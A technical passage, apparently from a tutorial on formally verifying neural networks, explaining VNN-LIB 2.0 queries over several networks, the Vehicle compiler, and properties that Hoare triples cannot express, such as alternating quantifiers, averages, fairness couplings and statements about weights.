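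Hidden variables depend more closely on the ONNX file. The string "encoding" names an intermediate result in that file, so the query may fail if a new export changes the name. But hidden variables let users write conditions on internal values, such as the vector that an encoder passes to a decoder. The solver still has to find an input that produces this vector. With the boxes that Mangal and colleagues used, this requirement would exclude vectors that no input produces, but the solver would have to analyse the whole encoder, not just ResNet18's final layer.

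A query that calls one network twice must declare it twice. Each call then has its own variables, which prevents the two calls from sharing an input variable by mistake. If the first declaration names the network `f`, the second can contain the line `(equal-to f)`, which requires both names to refer to the same ONNX file. The line `(isomorphic-to f)` requires the same graph structure but allows different weights, such as those produced by retraining or rounding.

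These lines give the solver information that it lacked when users merged the networks, without changing the query's meaning. A solver can compute the bounds for two equal networks once. For isomorphic networks, the lines establish which neurons correspond, and NeuroDiff and VeryDiff need this information to track differences. *VNN-LIB 2.0* predicts a drastic gain in efficiency but reports no experiments. Any gain requires a solver with an algorithm that uses the information.

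### An ε-equivalence query line by line

The networks f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(1.9x) − ReLU(x) differ by at most 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. The triple was

```
{ x₁ = x₂ ∧ −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 }
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{ −0.1 ≤ y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.1 }
```

In VNN-LIB 2.0, after the line with the version number, it becomes

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X1 real [1])
  (declare-output Y1 real [1]))

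(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
  (declare-input X2 real [1])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))

(assert (>= X1[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X1[0] 1.0))
(assert (== X1[0] X2[0]))

(assert (or (> (- Y1[0] Y2[0]) 0.1)
            (< (- Y1[0] Y2[0]) -0.1)))
```

The two declarations replace the two calls. Each input and output is a list with one entry, written `X1[0]`, `Y1[0]` and so on because counting starts at zero.

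The next three lines are the precondition, which we copy without negating. The bounds on `X1[0]` also apply to `X2[0]`, because the third line makes the two equal.

The final assertion is the negated postcondition. VNN-LIB has no symbol for the absolute value, so we join the two cases, a difference above 0.1 and a difference below −0.1, with "or".

The solver should return "unsatisfiable", since the triple holds. When a query is satisfiable, the solver returns only the inputs. We then run both networks on them to get the outputs, which also confirms that the counterexample is genuine.

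### What the grammar leaves out

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query must index every variable down to a single number, so stating that two images are equal takes a separate equation for each pixel. For two networks that read 784-pixel images of digits, the precondition needs 784 equations, plus 1,568 inequalities if every pixel has a lower and an upper bound. The negated postcondition for ten outputs has 20 cases, two for each output.

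The grammar also has no "not" and no implication. It can still express formulas that use them, because we can rewrite A → B as "not A, or B" and move each "not" inwards until it reaches a comparison. The negation of < is >=, and the negation of == is !=, both of which the grammar contains.

To find a violation of Top-1 equivalence, we write one case for each class i that f might predict. In each case, f's score for i is higher than its scores for all other classes, and g's score for at least one other class is at least as high as its score for i. With ten classes, this takes 180 comparisons, which are tedious to write by hand but easy to generate with a program.

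The Manhattan distance is harder to express. Bollig uses an extra variable for each absolute difference, but VNN-LIB variables can only stand for values inside a declared network. We can avoid extra variables because the sum of the absolute differences exceeds ε exactly when some choice of plus or minus signs makes the signed differences add up to more than ε. With ten outputs, this gives 1,024 cases, one for each choice of signs.

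A third network avoids these cases. Let s be a small network that computes

|d₁| + … + |d₁₀|

from ten inputs, using |d| = ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d). We declare s, require each dᵢ to equal the difference between the i-th outputs of f and g, and assert that the output of s exceeds ε. The inputs of s now serve as the missing variables. Anyone who wants to trust the proof has to check the file for s as well, but it contains only 20 ReLUs.

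The grammar allows users to multiply two variables, so they can write the squared Euclidean distance. That distance makes the query nonlinear, and *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) notes that few neural network solvers support nonlinear constraints.

Queries contain no quantifiers either, so users cannot write a "for all" inside one. For every query, the verifier checks whether there exist inputs that satisfy the assertions.

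### Numeric types and relations between networks

The example query uses the type `real`, which lets the solver treat both networks as functions on real numbers. A user who wants a result about the computer's own arithmetic can use a type such as `float32` or `float64` instead.

The choice of number type can change the answer. Our query is unsatisfiable over the real numbers, but in `float64` a rounding error makes x = 1 a counterexample. Most current solvers work over the real numbers, and users explicitly accept this when they use the `real` type.

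VNN-LIB 2.0 requires both sides of a comparison, and all terms of a sum or difference, to have the same type. It does not convert types automatically, even where conversion would be safe. For example, every `float16` number is also a `float32` number, but a query cannot compare a `float16` variable with a `float32` variable.

The type rules make it hard to compare a network f with its quantised version g. Suppose f returns `float32` scores and g returns `int8` scores. The type checker accepts `(isomorphic-to f)` in the declaration of g, because isomorphic networks may use different numeric types. But it rejects `(- Y1[0] Y2[0])`, which subtracts scores of different types, so we can't write ε-equivalence in the usual way. If the input types also differ, we can't assert that the networks receive the same image, and a solver could choose a different one for each.

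Top-1 equivalence can still be expressed if the inputs have the same type. Each of its comparisons is between two scores from the same network, and "and" and "or" can join comparisons of different types.

For ε-equivalence, the simplest solution is a real-valued query, in which every variable has type `real`. The solver checks only that the shapes match those in the ONNX files, but its answer then applies to idealised versions of both networks. If the idealised version of g leaves out the rounding steps, the query no longer measures the error that quantisation introduces.

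Another solution is to declare a third network that only converts numbers from one type to the other, using ONNX's conversion operator. We assert that its input equals the output of g, and compare its output with the output of f. This keeps the types exact but requires a solver that supports the operator. Many engineers will not need either solution, because a quantised network can convert its scores back to `float32` before it returns them.

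### Defining a query without defining ONNX

The meaning of a VNN-LIB query depends on what the ONNX file computes, but ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write a semantics for part of the format, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date. ONNX also keeps changing, so a definition tied to one version would soon be out of date.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* solves this with what it calls a network theory, written Ψ. This is a list of everything that VNN-LIB needs to know about a model format:

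- which numeric types exist and which values they contain
- what counts as a model, what shapes its inputs and outputs have, and how to refer to its intermediate results
- when two models are isomorphic
- which function a model computes
- how arithmetic and comparisons work for each numeric type

Given such a theory, the paper can define exactly when a query is satisfiable. Let M be the models, X a choice of values for all their inputs, and a₁, …, aₙ the assertions. The query is true if

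∃X. a₁ ∧ … ∧ aₙ

where the values of the hidden variables and outputs come from running the models M on X. Only the inputs are free. The LRA encoding also has variables for the hidden neurons, but the inputs determine their values, so for ReLU networks over the real numbers both approaches have the same satisfying inputs.

The paper uses the same definition for real-valued queries, but replaces Ψ with a theory that has a single numeric type and assigns each model a function on real numbers. Everything else is unchanged.

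This definition makes VNN-LIB itself precise but leaves ONNX undefined. Proving that a solver is correct for real ONNX files therefore first requires a theory that describes every ONNX operator in them.

Network theories can also make it harder to compare old and new networks, because each version of ONNX's operator set has its own theory. The query doesn't name the version, so the solver reads it from the model files and should report an error if the versions differ. If engineers exported f three years ago and have just exported its successor g with newer software, they may have to convert one of the files before they can compare the networks, and the converted file is no longer the one they deployed. *VNN-LIB 2.0* mentions discussions about relaxing this rule for compatible versions.

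The standard's developers also wrote all these definitions in Agda, a programming language in which a computer checks definitions and proofs. This rules out some ambiguities and inconsistencies that a reader of the written standard could miss. The Agda definitions also give researchers a starting point for proving that a solver follows the standard, though they do not prove this for any solver themselves.

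### Writing specifications in meaningful units

People who write specifications think in units such as metres or degrees, but a network's inputs are usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting proofs across the two representations the embedding gap. Their tool Vehicle lets users write a specification in the original units and translates it into queries for a solver. Their paper *Vehicle* (2025) demonstrates the tool on a small model of a car in a crosswind.

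The road is 6 metres wide, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25 metres. While the car is on the road, the reading is therefore between −3.25 and 3.25. A network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change v in the car's sideways velocity. The specification is

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |v + 2x − y| < 1.25

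Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road, provided the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per time step. The proof is by induction over the time steps and does not use the network's weights.

But the network does not read x and y in metres. It reads the scaled values

x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (y + 4)/8

We can translate the specification by hand. The bounds of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Since x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4, the term 2x − y becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. A violation therefore satisfies one of these inequalities:

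v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25

v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75

Vehicle does this calculation automatically and produces two queries, one for each kind of violation. Someone who knows cars but not the network can check the specification in metres, but could not easily check the numbers 5.25 and 2.75. If the solver finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

Once Marabou has found both queries unsatisfiable, Vehicle exports the specification to Agda for the rest of the proof about the car. Agda relies on Vehicle's record of Marabou's answers and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file, and does not recheck the result for the network. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until they verify the new network.

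So the conclusion that the car stays on the road depends on the Agda proof and on Vehicle and Marabou being free of errors. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translation into solver queries is correct, but they have not proved that the export to Agda is. They plan to have solvers produce certificates that a proof assistant can check directly. The export now also covers the proof assistants Rocq and Isabelle, according to the Vehicle README.

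Vehicle can also turn a specification into a loss function, which measures how badly a network violates the specification, so that training can reduce the violation. This training does not guarantee that the network satisfies the specification, so engineers still have to verify the network afterwards.

### Compiling a relation between two networks

In Vehicle, the ε-equivalence of f and g takes a few lines:

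```
@network
f : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]

@network
g : Tensor Real [1] -> Tensor Real [1]

@property
close : Bool
close = forall x . -1 <= x ! 0 <= 1 =>
          -0.1 <= f x ! 0 - g x ! 0 <= 0.1
```

The expression `x ! 0` is the first entry of x. The user passes x to both networks and doesn't have to negate anything or write an equation between two inputs.

The compiler has to remove x, because a VNN-LIB query may contain only the networks' own variables. It introduces an input variable for each call, here X1 and X2, and records that both equal x. It then substitutes X1 for x everywhere, which leaves the equation X1 = X2.

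In general the compiler has to solve equations to do this. In an example from Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, the specification is about two numbers a₀ and a₁, but the network receives a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁. If the network's inputs are x₀ and x₁, the compiler finds that a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2, and rewrites the conditions on a₀ and a₁ in terms of x₀ and x₁.

The standard method for solving linear equations with n unknowns takes time proportional to n³, or about 480 million steps for a 784-pixel image of a digit. The compiler usually avoids this by treating an image as a single unknown for as long as possible, handling individual pixels only where the specification does. When Daggitt and colleagues turned this shortcut off, compiling robustness specifications soon took too long, even for fairly small networks. With it on, compilation time for robustness and monotonicity grew in proportion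 to the number of inputs, which ranged from 100 to 6,000. The full ACAS Xu specification compiled into 42 queries in about half a second.

The compiler also removes unnecessary copies of networks. For a specification that requires f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1, a simple translation creates two copies of f with the same input. The compiler reduces the solver's work by merging calls whose inputs must be equal, even if this follows only indirectly from other equations. In the paper's main example, it reduces four calls to two.

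The compiled queries omit some information that VNN-LIB 2.0 can express. The subset of the language that Daggitt and colleagues use leaves out `equal-to`, and their example declares the two remaining copies of f as f1 and f2 without indicating that they are the same network. A solver would have to determine this from the model files.

### The limits of Vehicle

Vehicle accepts both "for all" and "there exists", but it rejects specifications in which one occurs inside the scope of the other. The manual page Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* gives the example

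```
forall y . exists x . f x == y
```

which states that f can produce every possible output. A solver can search for one set of inputs, but here it would have to find a suitable x for every y. Rewriting the formula does not help. The manual also rejects a version that contains only "for all", because it has a "not" between the two quantifiers, and "not for all" means "there exists one for which it is false".

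Vehicle can handle two quantifiers side by side. If a specification requires that every output is at least 0.5 and that some output is at least 0.75, Vehicle checks the two parts separately and combines the answers.

Vehicle also rejects conditions that multiply quantified variables together, such as x·x > 2, because of a limit in its solver. The compilation algorithm could handle nonlinear conditions in some cases, but the manual lists Marabou as the only solver that Vehicle can run, and Daggitt and colleagues stress that Vehicle does not extend the class of properties that Marabou can verify. According to the manual's *Networks* page, Vehicle also limits each network to one input tensor and one output tensor, although VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several.

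A Vehicle specification may contain several networks, and users pass one file for each when they run the tool. Vehicle can write the queries in Marabou's format or in VNN-LIB. The compiler experiments measured only how long Vehicle took to produce queries, not how quickly a solver can answer those that involve several networks.

### CAISAR and DNNV

CAISAR and DNNV also let users write specifications in a more readable language than VNN-LIB. CAISAR uses WhyML, a language for program verification, and DNNV uses a language based on Python. Both are designed mainly to make the same specification work with many solvers, while Vehicle's main concerns are units, training and proof assistants. According to its 2023 release notes, CAISAR can produce VNN-LIB output for the solvers nnenum and α,β-CROWN, and can translate ONNX networks into formulas for general SMT solvers.

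According to Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, specifications in both tools can contain only one call to one network. This is out of date for CAISAR, whose developers announced in June 2024 that version 2.0 can verify properties of several networks, including networks that feed into each other.

For specifications that fit certain patterns, CAISAR automatically merges all the networks and parts of the specification into a new ONNX file. Users don't have to write a merging script and risk mistakes in it, and they can use solvers that accept only one network. But the solver still verifies a different file from the ones engineers deploy, so a proof about the deployed networks depends on CAISAR having merged them correctly.

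### Support among solvers

*VNN-LIB 2.0* reports that the teams behind several leading solvers have committed to the new standard. Those solvers may not accept queries with several networks, because a solver can follow the standard while handling only one. The standard includes a common set of commands through which a solver can report what it supports. The developers chose this design so that nobody would have to implement all the new features at once.

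They also tried to make the change easy. Daggitt's announcement describes free libraries that read and type-check queries, 2 to 1,000 times faster than the parsers in some existing solvers. He planned for a group of students to offer to upgrade solvers in early 2026. The VNN-LIB package for Python can convert queries into the format of earlier competitions, which should help developers who don't want to rewrite the internals of their solvers.

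VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these solvers, should be the main test of how many accept the new queries. At a workshop in January 2026, its organisers presented both VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0 as benchmark formats, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* states that the 2026 competition will include benchmarks in the new format. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set a deadline of 8 May for new benchmarks and scheduled the results for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon.

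None of these announcements mentions a benchmark with several networks or a solver that accepts such a benchmark, so they do not show how far solvers have adopted this part of the standard. A benchmark in the new format may still contain only one network. Users who want to compare two networks with a solver that reports support for only one still have to merge them first.

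## What these specifications cannot say

Even when a solver accepts several networks in one query, it can only check triples. A triple states that something holds for all inputs, and its conditions are equations and inequalities between numbers. Many requirements do not have this form. Some could be expressed by adding a symbol to the language, such as "there exists" or an average. Others contain a concept that nobody has defined, so a new symbol would not help.

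One requirement can have both problems. "The two networks differ by at most 0.01 on average" needs a symbol for averages. If the average is over the images that a car's camera will record next year, it also needs a definition of those images.

| Requirement | Formula | What a triple lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Every output of f is also an output of g | ∀x ∃x′. g(x′) = f(x) | "there exists" after "for all" |
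| f and g are close on average | E[d(f(x), g(x))] ≤ 0.01 | averages |
| No weight in f exceeds 2 | ∀u ∀v. w(u, v) ≤ 2 | access to the weights |
| A recurrent network's output never exceeds 1 | ∀n ∀x₁, …, xₙ. R(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ 1 | inputs of any length |

In these formulas, E is the expected value, d is a distance, and w(u, v) is the weight on the connection from neuron u to neuron v.

### For every input there is another

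A replacement controller may have to be able to give every command the old one could, which is the first requirement in the table. The formula for this requirement has a "there exists" inside the scope of a "for all", which logicians call quantifier alternation.

Vehicle rejects such specifications, and VNN-LIB cannot express them. Even a counterexample, an x for which no x′ works, is hard to confirm. Running g cannot establish that no x′ works, because there are infinitely many to try.

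Specifications with alternating quantifiers can still be decided for ReLU networks using linear real arithmetic (LRA). Bollig defines a specification language called NNL, which extends LRA with statements of the form N(x) = y, for a network N, and allows quantifiers in any order. He translates every NNL formula about ReLU networks into pure LRA, which remains decidable when quantifiers alternate, although the worst case takes much more computation.

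One way to decide such a formula is to remove its quantifiers from the inside out. We can do this for f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(1.9x) − ReLU(x) with inputs between −1 and 1. The statement "some x′ between −1 and 1 gives g(x′) = y" is equivalent to 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.9, which no longer mentions x′. The corresponding condition for f is 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. The requirement therefore becomes

∀y. (0 ≤ y ≤ 1 ⇒ 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.9)

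and y = 0.95 shows that it is false. With f and g exchanged it is true.

If the inputs are unbounded, both networks can produce every number from 0 upwards, so the requirement holds in both directions. We can prove this with an ordinary triple if we say which x₂ to use for each x₁:

```
{ 9x₂ = 10x₁ }
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)
{ y₁ = y₂ }
```

For positive x₁, the first network returns x₁ and the second returns 0.9 · (10/9)x₁ = x₁. For all other x₁, both return 0. The triple alone is not enough, because it is vacuously true for any x₁ that has no x₂ satisfying the precondition. We also have to know that every x₁ has such an x₂.

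Nagasamudram and colleagues turn this method into a general technique for pairs of programs. Their for-all-exists judgement holds if, from related starting states, every run of the first program has a matching run of the second that makes the postcondition true. A network has only one run on a given input, so the difference between "every run" and "some run" matters only if a program can choose the input. Their language allows this with the command "havoc", which sets a variable to an arbitrary value. The first program would choose x₁ and run f, and the second would choose x₂ and run g.

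The user then supplies a filter, such as 9x₂ = 10x₁, which discards all runs of the second program that do not satisfy it. Without a further check, the method would be unsound, because the filter "false" discards every run and any postcondition then holds. So the technique adds a check, before the filter, that at least one choice of x₂ passes. If the check always succeeds and the postcondition holds for all remaining pairs of runs, the for-all-exists judgement is true. Existing tools for "all pairs" properties can verify both parts.

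In one of their examples, the first program picks an integer x, and the second picks an integer y and doubles it. The final values match only if x = 2y, and the check fails because not every integer is even. Our filter would also fail if both networks accepted only whole numbers, or only inputs between −1 and 1, since x₁ = 1 would need x₂ = 10/9.

Someone still has to come up with the filter. We could always use g(x₂) = f(x₁), but then the inserted check would be the original requirement, and the problem would be no easier.

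### Triples about sets of runs

*Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) changes the Hoare triple so that P and Q describe sets of states rather than single states. {P} C {Q} then means that if a set of states satisfies P, the set of all states that result from running C on them satisfies Q.

If the starting set contains one state for every x between −1 and 1, and C is y := f(x), the postcondition can require that for every v between 0 and 1, the final set contains a state with y = v. It can also combine claims about all runs with claims about some runs.

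Dardinier and Müller prove that their logic is sound and complete for properties of the set of terminating runs. The logic can also disprove a specification, because the existence of a bad run is itself a property of that set. Verifiers for neural networks can already disprove a specification by returning a counterexample, so the useful addition for networks is the ability to mix universal and existential quantifiers.

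Hypra, a verifier for this logic, does not handle relations between different programs, according to Nagasamudram and colleagues. We could get around this by putting both networks into one program:

```
if t = 1 then y := f(x) else y := g(x)
```

The starting set contains every allowed x twice, once with t = 1 and once with t = 2. The postcondition requires that for every final state with t = 1, there is one with t = 2 and the same y. Neither logic comes with a solver for networks, so deciding a formula with alternating quantifiers would still be the hard step for large networks.

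### Smallest bounds and nearest inputs

Some statements seem to need alternation but can do without it. "0.1 is the smallest valid bound on the difference between f and g" means that 0.1 is valid and every smaller bound fails:

(∀x. |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ 0.1) ∧ (∀ε′ < 0.1 ∃x. |f(x) − g(x)| > ε′)

If the region is a closed box, there is an input where the difference is largest, so we can replace the second part with ∃x. |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ 0.1. Two queries are then enough. The first searches for a difference above 0.1 and should find none. The second searches for a difference of at least 0.1, and for x between −1 and 1 it finds x = 1. Vehicle accepts this form because neither quantifier is nested inside the other.

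The replacement can fail when the precondition excludes its boundary. If the precondition is x < 1 instead of x ≤ 1, the smallest valid bound is still 0.1, but no input reaches it, so the second query finds nothing.

Grohe, Steegmans and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, give an example from explanations of refused loans. An applicant with features a wants to know the smallest change that would lead to approval. They write this as

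F(x) > 0.9 ∧ ∀y. (F(y) > 0.9 ⇒ d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a))

where F is the network's score. For a ReLU network and a rejected applicant, this formula has no solution. If F(x) is above 0.9, we can move x slightly towards a, and because F is continuous its score stays above 0.9. So there is always a closer approved applicant. With ≥ 0.9 in both places the formula works as intended.

To find such an x, we have to solve a formula with a "for all" inside it. If somebody already has a candidate, such as an x at distance 2 from a, one run shows whether it gets approval, and an ordinary triple covers the rest:

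```
{ d(y, a) < 2 }
r ← F(y)
{ r < 0.9 }
```

Bounds on how steeply a network can change also fit, as long as we fix the constant. A network with one output has Lipschitz constant 5 if its output never changes by more than 5 times the distance between two inputs:

```
{ true }
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← f(x₂)
{ |y₁ − y₂| ≤ 5 · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ }
```

In the L∞ norm, a violation means that the output changes by more than 5 times the change in each input coordinate, which can be written as a list of linear inequalities. If the constant 5 were a variable L, the formula would multiply L by the distance and would no longer be in linear real arithmetic (LRA). A formula that uses the Euclidean distance is also outside LRA. However, the largest difference in any coordinate is never more than the Euclidean distance, so a constant of 5 proved for the L∞ norm is also valid for the Euclidean distance, though it may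 be larger than necessary.

### Averages

Our f and g differ by 0 for negative x and by 0.1x for positive x. If x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the average difference is

½ ∫₀¹ 0.1x dx = 0.025

which is a quarter of the worst case. A triple cannot contain this integral, and allowing more quantifiers would not help. Grohe and colleagues prove this for a logic they call FO(**R**, F). It has unrestricted quantifiers over the real numbers, addition, multiplication, and a symbol F for the network's function. It can define derivatives by writing out the textbook definition of a limit, but it cannot express the statement that the integral of F from 0 to 1 is zero.

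The proof starts with two finite sets of points between 0 and 1 that have no point in common. It defines a sawtooth function F with an upward tooth at each point of the first set, a downward tooth of the same size at each point of the second, and the value 0 elsewhere. The integral of F is zero exactly when the two sets have equally many points. A formula for the integral would therefore give one that compares the sizes of two finite sets, and logicians already knew that no such formula exists in this kind of logic.

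These specifications can express an average over a finite test set as a sum with one term per image, but we can compute that average by running the networks. A more interesting specification lets each image vary within its own small box and bounds the average difference between the networks. Its postcondition sums over one pair of calls per image. Because the images vary independently, the largest possible sum is the sum of each image's largest difference, which we can find one image at a time.

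We can also bound an average over a whole region with ordinary triples by dividing it into parts. If the probability of part i is pᵢ, and the networks differ by at most εᵢ there, the average difference is at most

p₁ε₁ + … + pₖεₖ

For f and g, we can split the inputs into x ≤ 0 and x > 0. Each part has probability ½, and the bounds are 0 and 0.1, which gives ½ · 0 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.05. Splitting the positive part again at 0.5 lowers this to ½ · 0 + ¼ · 0.05 + ¼ · 0.1 = 0.0375. Further splits bring it as close to 0.025 as we like.

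A verifier can supply the εᵢ but not the pᵢ. For the uniform distribution, the pᵢ are the sizes of intervals. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs from a car, but engineers can estimate each pᵢ from recorded images. The final bound is then a statistical estimate that holds only if future images resemble the recorded ones.

### Demographic parity and couplings

Demographic parity requires a network to approve two groups at the same rate:

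P(f(x) = yes | group A) = P(f(x) = yes | group B)

In practice, people usually allow a small gap between groups' approval rates. Comparing these rates differs from the fairness property in earlier triples, which compares two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature. A network could treat both applicants in every such pair alike and still approve a smaller share of one group because its members have lower incomes.

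Cryptographers can prove statements of this kind with probabilistic relational Hoare logic (pRHL), which compares programs that make random choices. Its judgement c₁ ~ c₂ : P ⇒ Q has the same form as Benton's, but each program produces a probability distribution over final states instead of a single state. The judgement holds if, for all starting states related by P, we can pair up the results of the two programs so that Q is true for every pair. The pairing, called a coupling, must respect both distributions.

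For example, suppose applicants have a single feature x, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0.1 and 1.1 in group B. The network approves anyone with x ≥ 0.6, so it approves 40 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. If we couple each applicant x₁ from group A with the applicant x₂ = x₁ + 0.1 from group B, the two decisions differ only if x₁ is between 0.5 and 0.6, which has probability 0.1. The gap between the approval rates cannot exceed the probability that coupled decisions differ, so it is at most 0.1, which equals the actual gap.

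The choice of coupling matters as much as the choice of alignment does in proofs about ordinary programs. If we paired the applicants at random, the decisions would differ half the time, and we could only conclude that the gap is at most 0.5.

Once we have chosen a coupling, part of the proof is an ordinary triple:

```
{ 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ x₂ = x₁ + 0.1 }
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← f(x₂)
{ y₁ = yes → y₂ = yes }
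```

This contains no probabilities, yet it proves that the network approves group B at least as often as group A. The distributions matter only in the separate argument that x₁ + 0.1 has group B's distribution when x₁ has group A's. In pRHL, a rule for random sampling covers this argument.

To use pRHL for real networks, we would need a program that samples the inputs. We would also need a coupling between the groups, which is easy to find for one feature but hard for fifty correlated ones. pRHL requires Q to hold for every coupled pair, so it cannot directly state that an average distance is at most 0.01. Quantitative extensions replace Q with a bound on an expected value. For the average difference between f and g, they would use the coupling that gives both networks the same x, but someone would still have to compute or bound the integral.

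### Statements about the weights

A network with two hidden neurons that computes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) gives the same output on every input as a network with one hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x). No triple about inputs and outputs can distinguish the two networks. Statements such as "the network has at most one hidden neuron" therefore need a language that can describe the network's structure.

Grohe and colleagues compare languages of both kinds. FO(**R**, F) treats the network as a black box. Their white-box language, FO(SUM), treats it as a graph with weights on its connections and a bias on each neuron. Its quantifiers range over the neurons instead of the real numbers, and it has arithmetic, if-then-else and sums. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, this formula states that the output is positive for the input value val:

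0 < b(out) + Σᵤ w(u, out) · ReLU(w(in, u) · val + b(u))

The sum covers all hidden neurons u, so the same formula works for any number of them. FO(SUM) can also find neurons that hardly matter for a given input, by checking whether leaving neuron z out of every sum changes the output by less than ε.

FO(SUM) can express the integrals that FO(**R**, F) cannot, provided that we know the number of layers. Take the function

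h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays there. A hidden neuron with weight w and bias b changes the slope at x = −b/w, so the three neurons give the points 0, 1 and 2. Between neighbouring points the function is a straight line, and the area under it is the distance between the points times the average of the two heights. Here the areas are ½ and ½, so the integral is 1. FO(SUM) can express every step of this calculation as a sum over pairs of neurons. If several neurons have the same point, it divides by the number of duplicates.

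In return, FO(SUM) gives up the ability to say "for all real numbers x". The main theorem of Grohe and colleagues shows that, for linear statements, this is no loss:

**Fix the number of inputs and the number of layers. For every closed statement in FO(R, F) that uses only linear arithmetic, there is an FO(SUM) formula that is true of exactly those networks whose functions satisfy the statement.**

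The theorem covers layered ReLU networks with layers of any width and a linear output neuron. A closed statement has no free variables, so it is either true or false. It may contain alternating quantifiers. Grohe and colleagues present the theorem for one output and note that their treatment generalises to several. We can therefore include relations between two networks by placing f and g side by side as one network with two outputs.

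The proof replaces the infinitely many real numbers with finitely many cells. The function is linear on each of finitely many pieces, and the pieces have flat boundaries. These boundaries and the conditions in the statement divide the space into cells, and the choice of point within a cell makes no difference. The proof names each cell with a list of neurons, so a quantifier over real numbers becomes a quantifier over neurons.

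FO(SUM) is an abstraction of SQL, the standard database language, and Grohe and colleagues summarise their theorem as "SQL can verify neural networks." The theorem shows what the language can express but does not provide a practical method. A network with another layer needs a different query, and the theorem does not bound the size of the query as the number of inputs grows from 2 to 784.

Grohe and colleagues prove that without the condition on the number of layers, FO(SUM) cannot express any nontrivial property of the function a network computes, not even F(0) = 0. A formula can follow connections only for a fixed number of steps, and a deep enough network has more layers than that. A language with recursion can continue layer by layer. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) discusses IFP(SUM), such an extension of FO(SUM). *Recursive querying of neural networks via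 weighted structures* (2026) also represents the inputs as an ordered list instead of a fixed set of names, so that one formula can apply to networks with different numbers of inputs.

Engineers do not need any of these languages to check one network for large weights, since a short script can read the weights from the file. A query language is more useful for searching a large collection of models. Grohe and colleagues suggest this use for companies that accumulate many poorly documented networks.

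Statements about training are further out of reach. "This network never saw patient records" is a claim about history. Two companies could arrive at identical weights from different data, and any formula about the function or the weights would then be true of both networks or of neither. We can specify the training program instead, with the data as its input:

```
{ D₁ and D₂ differ in one record }
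w₁ ← train(D₁) ∧ w₂ ← train(D₂)
{ ‖w₁ − w₂‖ ≤ ε }
```

This is an ordinary relational triple with a precise meaning. But its program contains a loop that runs millions of times, so proving the triple requires the loop invariants that we could avoid for networks.

### Sequences of any length

A recurrent network computes each new hidden state from the previous state and the next input vector. An ordinary triple can cover input sequences of one fixed length, but specifying a property for sequences of every length would take infinitely many triples.

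A loop invariant can replace them. Suppose that the hidden state is a single number h, which starts at 0, and that each step computes

h := ReLU(0.5h + 0.5x)

for an input x between 0 and 1. If h is between 0 and 1 before a step, it is between 0 and 1 afterwards. This is a triple about one step, which a solver can check, and it follows by induction that h never exceeds 1 however long the sequence is.

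The same argument works for two networks. Let the second network compute ReLU(0.5h + 0.45x), and let both read the same sequence:

```
{ −0.1 ≤ h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.1 ∧ x₁ = x₂ ∧ 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 }
k₁ ← f(h₁, x₁) ∧ k₂ ← g(h₂, x₂)
{ −0.1 ≤ k₁ − k₂ ≤ 0.1 }
```

Here k₁ and k₂ are the new states. Each step halves the old difference and adds at most 0.05, so a difference of 0.1 can become at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. Since both states start at 0, they stay within 0.1 of each other at every step. If the weight on h were 1 instead of 0.5, each step could add 0.05 without reducing the old difference, and no fixed bound would hold for sequences of every length.

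Tools can search for such invariants, but no tool can succeed for every recurrent network, because Bollig proves that even simple questions about all sequences are undecidable.

### Generated text

Language models add another loop. In Bollig's definition, a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) outputs a symbol, appends it to the text so far, and repeats this until it outputs an end symbol. If it never does, the result is undefined. Partial and total correctness therefore differ for generated text, although they coincide for a single pass through a network.

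Deployed models usually sample each symbol at random from the probabilities the network computes. Softmax gives every symbol a probability above zero, so a model can produce any finite text unless the sampling procedure excludes unlikely symbols. Without such exclusions, the for-all-exists requirement that a new model never write a text the old one could not have written is trivially true of any two models.

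A useful requirement has to limit probabilities:

P(text ∈ B | prompt) ≤ 10⁻⁶

where B is a set of unwanted texts. The probability of one text is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, and we have to add these products over all texts in B. A triple over linear arithmetic contains none of this, but the formula has an exact meaning if B does. "Texts that contain this telephone number" is an exact definition of B. "Texts that give dangerous medical advice" is not, and a second network that labels texts could only stand in for it, with the same weaknesses as the stop-sign detector.

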